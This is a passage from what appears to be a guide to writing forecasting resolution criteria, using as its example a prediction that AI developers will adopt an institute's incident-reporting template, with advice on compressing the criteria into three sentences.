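Under the template's twelfth clause, the resolver considers intent only to interpret unclear wording. A resolver who could overrule clear wording might keep the prediction from failing when a law takes effect one day late, but could also do so in less deserving cases. Cancelling the prediction when doubtful items would decide it is closer to what Kalshi did. The institute then gets no score, but a funder can still learn something from the two counts.

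### If there is room for only three sentences

A grant application or a newsletter may not have room for twelve clauses. The institute should then drop the documents half entirely, because it needs several clauses of its own. It should keep the definition of use, the exclusion of paid adopters and self-generated evidence, and the outside resolver:

> By 31 December 2027, at least five AI developers will have either published a policy that requires our incident-reporting template or used the template to file an incident report. The count excludes developers that we or our funders own or pay, and adoptions that only we report. An outside resolver, named on our website, will publish the result by 31 January 2028.

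The probability would need another estimate, and the figures above suggest about 37%. One sentence can exclude many outcomes if it lists them specifically. For example, FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses one sentence to rule out executive orders, agency rulemaking and state law in a question about a federal law on self-driving vehicles.

The short version has no rule for rival standards, former employees or a template that the institute never publishes. If there is room for a fourth sentence, it should state what the resolver does when the result is unclear, because with so few other rules, most disputes will fall under that one.
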